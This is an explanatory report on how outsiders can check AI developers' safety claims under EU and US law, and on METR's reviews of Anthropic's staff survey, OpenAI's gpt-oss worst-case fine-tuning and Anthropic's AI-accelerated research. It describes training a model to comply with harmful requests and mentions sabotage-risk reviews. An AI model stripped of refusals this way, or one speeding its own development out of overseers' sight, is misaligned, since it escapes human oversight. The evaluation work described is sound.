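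Each applicant must belong to a research organisation, declare independence from relevant commercial interests and promise to publish the results free of charge. Applicants must also disclose the project's funding and explain why they need the data and how they will protect it. According to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, researchers don't have to be based in the EU, but they need a separate application for each platform.

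Researchers can apply for access through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, usually Ireland, makes the final decision. In September 2025 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services. The regulator making the decision has 80 working days, or longer if it can justify the delay.

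If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" with a deadline and conditions of access. The regulator has to consider the company's interests when it sets these terms. It can require the researchers to work in a secure computing environment, as Krewski's team did in the Six Cities reanalysis.

The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, it can argue either that it does not have the data or that handing them over would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. Under the European Commission's rules, commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, though they can justify stricter conditions of access. Exemption 4 in American public-records law is less favourable to outsiders.

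A company that disagrees with the regulator's answer can propose mediation and must pay for it. The regulator can decline to take part, and if mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands. Either side can also go to court. In Ireland, a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal as soon as the request arrives, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

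The decision, the request for mediation, its start and the mediation itself can take 80 + 5 + 20 + 40 = 145 working days, or 29 weeks. Another 30 days can pass while the company asks for changes and the regulator answers. Even without a lawsuit or an extension, the process can therefore take nearly eight months. That is much less than the 641 days Whitfield waited, but long enough for an AI developer to have replaced the model in question.

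### Applications and refusals

Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and the research subjects included AI features. Bruns reported that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in September that regulators had not yet approved any application for internal data. No study could therefore have used such data by then.

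Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the refusals in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar wanted TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the official portal opened and were refused on February 19, 2026. The application failed five of the Irish regulator's seven criteria. The team had not proved that its members were university researchers, because its documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. It had also said too little about its independence, data security, need for the data and how it would publish without exposing personal information.

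The applicants accept much of the blame. They applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance, and they prepared the application like a grant proposal, although it was a legal procedure. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and its data-protection and security staff from the start. The advice is sensible, but it favours large universities over small research groups.

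Goanta and Iamnitchi also point out that a team may not be allowed to show the data to anyone else, including peer reviewers. A reanalysis under Article 40 could then be as hard to check as the company's original figure, unless the regulator approves a second team.

The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests, about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results. It wanted to know how many people still visit other websites after a search and how many stop at the AI's answer. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) said the group was already using vetted access. That is hard to reconcile with Weller's statement less than two weeks later, and AlgorithmWatch described only a request.

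### The fine against X and the court cases

Researchers have had more success getting public data, though it depends on the company. X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. One of the three breaches was X's failure to give researchers access to public data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the Commission found X had set restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews, imposed tight quotas and blocked scraping, the automated collection of public pages. The Commission also rejected X's narrow definition of systemic risk. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access*, it decided that companies may not turn researchers away merely because they lack an institution,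 and that Article 40(12) does not require researchers to be in the EU. High fees can also be unlawful if researchers have no alternative.

These findings help anyone who wants to test a public service on a small budget. But they came more than two years after the duty began, and they concern data that outsiders could already see at least in part. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

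Other companies have disputed whether the strict rules apply to them. Amazon and Zalando lost in the General Court and have appealed. In October 2026 the court rejected a similar challenge by the porn site Stripchat (Peers lists the cases). The EU's courts have not yet clarified whether researchers can sue a platform themselves or must wait for the Commission to act. But in February 2025 a Berlin court issued an interim order against X in a suit by the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International over public data on Germany's election.

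The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. But so far, hardly anyone seeking internal data has reached the stage at which a company could be fined for refusing to provide it.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). As of December 2026, researchers therefore cannot yet use Article 40 to get its data. Google's and Microsoft's search engines were already covered.

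It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but the chatbot often answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation does not seem to separate the two functions. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks along with those of search.

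If the broad reading is right, a vetted researcher might request the stored prompts, answers and grades behind a published rate of unsafe answers about self-harm, and recalculate it. Under a narrow reading, the researcher could probably ask only about how ChatGPT finds, ranks and cites websites. On either reading, Article 40 gives researchers data but not a model to test, so they could redo the analysis but not rerun the tests with the safeguards switched off. The article also doesn't cover a model that OpenAI has tested but never put into ChatGPT.

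### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, they must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

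Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but they don't have to publish their safety results. They must also keep technical documentation, including their evaluation methods and results, which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request.

Article 92 gives the AI Office the strongest power in any of the AI laws discussed here. The Office may test a model itself if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

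With that access, the Office could repeat a developer's test using the same model version, prompts and grader. But the experts would work for the Office, which would decide what they tested, and Article 78 would require them to keep trade secrets confidential. A university team that doubted a figure in a system card could not invoke Article 92 on its own.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for refusing access to a model, among other things. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office does not appear to have announced any use of its power to demand access. Before demanding access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's internal tests, so a dispute could end in an agreement the public never hears about.

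### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk before they release it in the EU. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five are enough to show what a test looks like but not to check its grading. In the invented example from the first section, a strict grader would reject 14 of the developer's 200 answers that the lenient one had passed, or 7%. The chance that five random samples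 include at least one of those 14 is about

1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30.

The Office would therefore miss the problem about 70% of the time unless it asked for more samples. Everyone else gets at most a summary of the report. Signatories must publish this summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

The Code goes further than the Act on outside testing. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test a model before release, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone qualified. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. (The exception for similar models applies here too.)

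A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules on good-faith testing, and normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. The Code comes much closer than Article 40 to giving outsiders what they need. An approved evaluator could test a helpful-only model, which paying customers cannot. But the developer sets the criteria for approving evaluators, and the Code does not require the developer to share its own prompts and graders so that evaluators can rerun its tests.

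### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that trains an equally capable model with fewer operations is exempt.

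A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of this risk and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can say so and still comply. An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

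Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't give the office or anyone else a right to test a model.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. This prohibition could matter more for safety figures than the duty to publish. A shareholder must show that a false number mattered to investors, but California's attorney general would have to show only that it was materially misleading about the risk. Publishing a weapons score that the developer had deliberately kept low might violate the law. An error in a refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests probably would not, because it has too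 little to do with catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with a maximum fine of $300 million under the AI Act for a company with $10 billion in turnover.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators rewrite it, which they did in early 2026. The final version resembles SB 53. Large frontier developers will have to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

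The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more useful to outsiders. It required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. It did not require them to share these records, but a court or a later law could have ordered their release. The rewrite replaced this requirement with duties modelled on California's.

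| Law | Must the developer publish a summary of its safety tests? | Can officials test the model? | Can independent researchers test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | No, but it must publish risk assessments and audit reports, with redactions | The Commission can inspect data and algorithms | No, but vetted researchers can request data |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, or experts they appoint | No |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The AI Act applies | Yes, if the developer accepts them |
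| SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risks | No | No |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, for catastrophic risks | No | No |

### Federal attempts to override state law

AI companies have complained about different rules in different states, and the Trump administration agrees. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a list of burdensome state laws and a proposal for a federal law that would override them. The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026.

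An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. If either happened, the public would lose the published summaries and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neither law gives independent researchers a right to test models, so their legal right to do so would not change.

### Confidentiality

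Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material private. Prompts about biological weapons could help someone make them, and a published jailbreak could help attackers until the developer fixes it. Test questions lose their value if they end up in the next model's training data. Competitors could learn how a company trains and protects its models from detailed evaluation records, and stored conversations may contain users' personal information.

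Social media companies made similar arguments against Article 40, claiming that their data were too sensitive for researchers, who would handle them carelessly. Bruns notes that the same platforms regularly sell these data. That is a good answer to a company that objects to sharing anything, but it is less convincing for a test of weapons knowledge. Developers do not sell such tests, and a university may not be able to protect one from a determined spy.

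Confidentiality is usually a reason to control access, not to refuse it. The DSA works on this principle. A regulator can make researchers use a secure environment, keep a log of what they do and withdraw access if they break the conditions. The procedure is slow and demanding. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organisational barriers, and the lack of any approval by September 2026 suggests that they are serious. For the most dangerous tests, it is probably safer for officials or a few cleared experts to do the checking, as Article 92 allows.

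With official testing, however, the public learns only what officials choose to reveal. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. California has also exempted incident reports and the summaries of internal risks from its Public Records Act, so a request for them would fail even if disclosure would do no harm. Only the legislature could remove this exemption, whereas the European Medicines Agency opened its Tamiflu reports by changing its own policy.

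## Checking the evidence without repeating the test

A developer can let outsiders review its private evidence instead of repeating its tests, even where no law requires it. The American nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has done several such reviews. It is best known for measuring how long a task AI models can complete on their own. In May 2026 it published a review of a claim that Anthropic had based largely on a survey of 16 employees.

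### The survey and its five revised answers

The claim comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026. One section covers models that could do researchers' jobs. Such a model might speed up science, including AI research, so much that it upset the balance of power between countries or let AI systems with dangerous goals do enormous harm. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe "very low" because it thought its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to do those jobs.

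Anthropic could no longer use its automated tests to rule out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the limit of 0.6 that Anthropic had set for ruling this out. On another set, it did about as well as the tasks allowed. In the model's system card, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on general impressions of the model and on the staff survey.

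Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own). It summarised the result in one sentence of the risk report: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card's fuller account in *Claude Opus 4.6*. At first, only 11 of the 16 thought such a replacement unlikely, while three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

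METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had not published this detail. It had counted this person with the others because he or she "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to report 15 answers of "under 50%" and one missing answer.

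METR also obtained the survey questions. At the top of the survey, Anthropic told participants that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level that calls for stricter safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thinks this wording may have nudged people towards lower estimates. The question also specified "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. Anthropic left that word out of the risk report, so participants had ruled out slightly less than a reader would suppose.

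Anthropic had a reason to check the five answers, because some of these employees had also said things that seemed to contradict their answers, for example that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. But Anthropic contacted only these five, whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, and correcting them could have moved the count the other way. Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic had in effect reminded the five how important it was not to say yes. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the follow-ups.

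### Why "under 50%" does not mean "very low"

The most reassuring answer participants could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee had to choose it whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%. Anthropic could have published the same sentence if all 16 had believed the chance was 45%. A larger survey would not have solved this, because 1,600 identical answers would still be consistent with any chance from zero to just under 50%.

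A standard calculation can limit the share of employees who think the model will probably qualify, but it doesn't give a tighter limit on the probability that the model will qualify. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees gives a particular answer, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 17% of all employees would give it, because 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05. This calculation also takes the revised answers at face value. In their first answers, five of the 16, or 31%, thought a replacement was likely or already possible, and the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 11% to 59%.

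METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how much AI raises their productivity. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Anthropic's participants gave estimates ranging from 30% to 700% for how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity.

Anthropic rated the risk very low because of the model's limited abilities, so it needed good evidence of those limits. It could fairly have argued instead that a model able to replace an entry-level researcher is still a long way from causing a catastrophe, so even a 45% chance that the model has that ability might leave a very low chance of catastrophe.

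The main flaw was visible without private access. Mowshowitz had already argued from the published documents that 50% was the wrong figure to ask about, and that even a 10% chance that the model had reached ASL-4 should be enough to treat it as ASL-4. With its access, METR confirmed which answers were available and found the missing response.

METR advised Anthropic to add an option such as "<1% chance" or let people enter any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, more participants, and a description of how long each had used the model. By then, Anthropic had surveyed only 18 staff about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and one of them thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher.

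### A conclusion METR accepted on other evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it found the evidence in the risk report inadequate to show this, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence.

METR relied heavily on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence, after months of public use, of any credible report that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private material, which included examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it, helped a little. METR counted this material as meaningful but insufficient evidence of lower risk.

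Evidence from months of public use comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. METR had used similar evidence earlier in the year in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which also concerned Opus 4.6. If the model had been dangerous in this way, the reviewers might have learned about it from news reports.

A better survey would not fix two other weaknesses METR found in Anthropic's argument. First, Anthropic considered only full automation, but AI progress could still speed up enormously if a model ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without explaining why models would master AI research first. METR thinks this assumption is probably right but did not investigate it in depth, because it lacks expertise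 in some of those fields.

### Anthropic's veto and the expected correction

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. On March 6, 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document with the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the risk report and some results of its monitoring for faster AI progress. The team could discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on March 25 and a draft of its review on April 14.

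Anthropic had a contractual right to redact information from METR's report before publication. It removed nothing, and METR could have told readers if it had. However, Anthropic could also veto the whole review. METR describes the process as a pilot and wants to limit companies to redactions in future. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if none appeared.

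METR finished two versions on April 27. The original covers the risk report as it then stood. The updated version drops two objections because METR expected Anthropic to acknowledge the missing answer and add the word "modest". METR recommends reading the original, which is sensible because the updated version's main findings no longer include the miscount. It is unclear whether Anthropic has published the corrected risk report.

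A reviewer also depends on the developer's honesty. METR's first review of this kind was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR said afterwards that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game them.

Documents can also leave out a fault. In a February report, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against people using its models to make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that the filters had not covered its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had used those platforms. METR had not reviewed that part of the report, but a reviewer who saw only a description of the filters would probably have missed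 the gap.

Such reviews are also largely optional. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

OpenAI asked outsiders for a review in 2025 because the test was too demanding for most of them to repeat. The company was about to release the weights of its gpt-oss models, which would let anyone retrain them, and it wanted to know whether an attacker could train the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to reach the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, a model at that threshold gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

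*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI simulated an attacker misusing an open-weight model. The researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology material and web browsing, and another on hacking challenges. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The biology version beat OpenAI's earlier o3 model by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold, and it concluded that the retrained models were also below it.

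In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such training, so it asked outsiders to criticise its methods instead. That is plausible, but OpenAI also did not release the retrained models. Doing so would have let others run the tests without paying for the training. It made a partial exception for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The two ran four more biology tests together, and the retrained model did about as well as o3 on them.

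The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on a different model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the researchers. According to METR (2025), OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

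OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) counts 22 recommendations. The company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The main ones were:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols | Adopted: it reran the models on a corrected version, because an earlier one had overstated scores, and added a similar new test |
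| Train the model on material more like ProtocolQA | Adopted: it had o3 insert errors into protocols for the model to find |
| Separate refusals from failures of ability | Adopted |
| State what money, skills and data a weaker attacker would have | Adopted |
| Publish clear criteria for "High" | Partly addressed, according to METR |
| In every test, let the model try several times and keep the best answer | Rejected: it expected little further gain |
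| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for "High" | Rejected: the test provided a unique signal |
| Use closed models' answers, where they do not refuse, to estimate a combined score | Rejected: closed models already refused few of the questions |

METR made 17 of the recommendations. It counts eight as implemented, but understood OpenAI to claim nine. The difference probably concerns the criteria for "High".

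The reviewers improved the test before OpenAI decided whether to release the model. The extra training data made the simulated attack stronger, and the corrected version of ProtocolQA made the scores more accurate. METR's review of Anthropic's survey, by contrast, came months after Opus 4.6 went on sale, and METR expected it to change only the wording of the risk report.

The gpt-oss reviewers never learned exactly what score would have counted as dangerous. This mattered because o3 had already beaten human experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's classification might depend on that one test. OpenAI first told METR that it made a holistic judgement based on test results, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for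 them or how it had registered them.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find, though some decline. It also reviews and approves what they publish. It asked METR to remove one passage that compared the published paper with an earlier draft when discussing the criteria for "High". METR agreed, told readers about the edit and said that its conclusions had not changed. Readers therefore know that METR thought a difference between the two versions was relevant to the criteria, but they don't know what the difference was.

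## METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

When METR reviewed Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, it worked from documents the company had chosen to send. Later in 2026, from August 12 to October 29, METR staff worked at Anthropic, studied internal data and questioned the company's researchers. They wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from AI. If AI speeds up its own development, a company has less time to find the dangers in one model before the next one arrives.

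### The data METR saw

METR published its findings on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The eleven-week assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and how staff use AI.

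*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's access exceeded its expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself, so it took Anthropic's benchmark scores as given. Its work combined reanalysis and review, with no rerun. If Anthropic had misconfigured a benchmark, as OpenAI did with HealthBench, the error would have carried over into METR's estimate unless someone at Anthropic had noticed it.

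METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already said publicly, in its August 2026 risk report, that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products. It also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

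METR read the private version of the same report, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Brinsa quotes it as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

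The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic could defend it by pointing out that it expected the real number to be lower. But nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3, just as a reader of the survey result could not tell a 1% chance from a 45% one.

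Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this team, read the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy and thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

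### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's own estimate comes mainly from a benchmark index. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to put models on one scale even if they took different tests, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. Epoch's method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

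where s sets how sharply scores rise as capability overtakes difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, and each model's C becomes its place on the index.

METR estimates that the best score by Anthropic's models on this scale rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did earlier.

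The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. If ten points near the top of the index represented only half as much real progress as ten points lower down, the later 19 points in the invented example would be worth 9.5 of the earlier ones, and the acceleration would disappear. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

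Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its models. If s is 1, a model whose capability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty by 2, 3 or 4 should score 88%, 95% or 98%, respectively. Near the top, a large gain in capability hardly changes the score, so a small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated capability.

| What the number describes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
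| The same, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, when METR included models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Indicator from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| How much faster Anthropic staff felt their best internal model made them | About 12 |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. METR gave it very little weight, which makes sense because programmers in METR's earlier trial felt faster while AI was slowing them down. Also, someone who writes experiments twelve times faster may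 still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

METR based its overall judgement of "about twice" on more than the index, and the team was not unanimous. The judgement applies only to tasks with a clear specification and a result that a computer can grade. It may not apply to messier work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

An outsider with an ordinary account could not have found this trend. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely. Anthropic gave METR the date each unreleased model became available to most of its employees, so that METR could place these models on the same timeline as the released ones.

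### The part due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

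These figures need careful handling, because METR's "twice as fast" and Anthropic's "factor of 2" are different quantities. METR compared Anthropic's progress now with its progress in an earlier period. In the public report, Anthropic compared its research with how fast the same research would go without AI. Suppose that progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI speeds it up by a factor of

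2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

That assumes AI contributed nothing to the earlier rate. If AI already accounted for a fifth of that progress, the factor would be 2 / (1.2 − 0.2) = 2. METR's central figures for October are therefore compatible with a speed-up above or below Anthropic's threshold. The 1.97 in Anthropic's own private report is stronger evidence that its August wording was too reassuring.

METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

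### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

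Readers can still see the index results and argue about the slope. But they cannot rerun the benchmarks on models that Anthropic never released, or repeat the reasoning METR used to narrow a range of 1.1 to 2.9 to a judgement of about 2. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration, such as a shortage of data or computing power. That finding is even harder to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

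METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to put it together. A different team might therefore have read it differently, so redacting it does more harm than if it had pointed clearly in one direction. Similarly, the 40% fall in Tesla's crash rate looked sound until someone outside the agency saw the mileage for each car.

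Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details could "accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, said much the same in a post on X, according to Brinsa. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check.

There is a real safety argument for the redactions, since if rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up could add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

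### The letters from Parliament

On November 27 Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business and science, wrote to Pip White, who runs Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland. He asked for the complete assessment by December 4 or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

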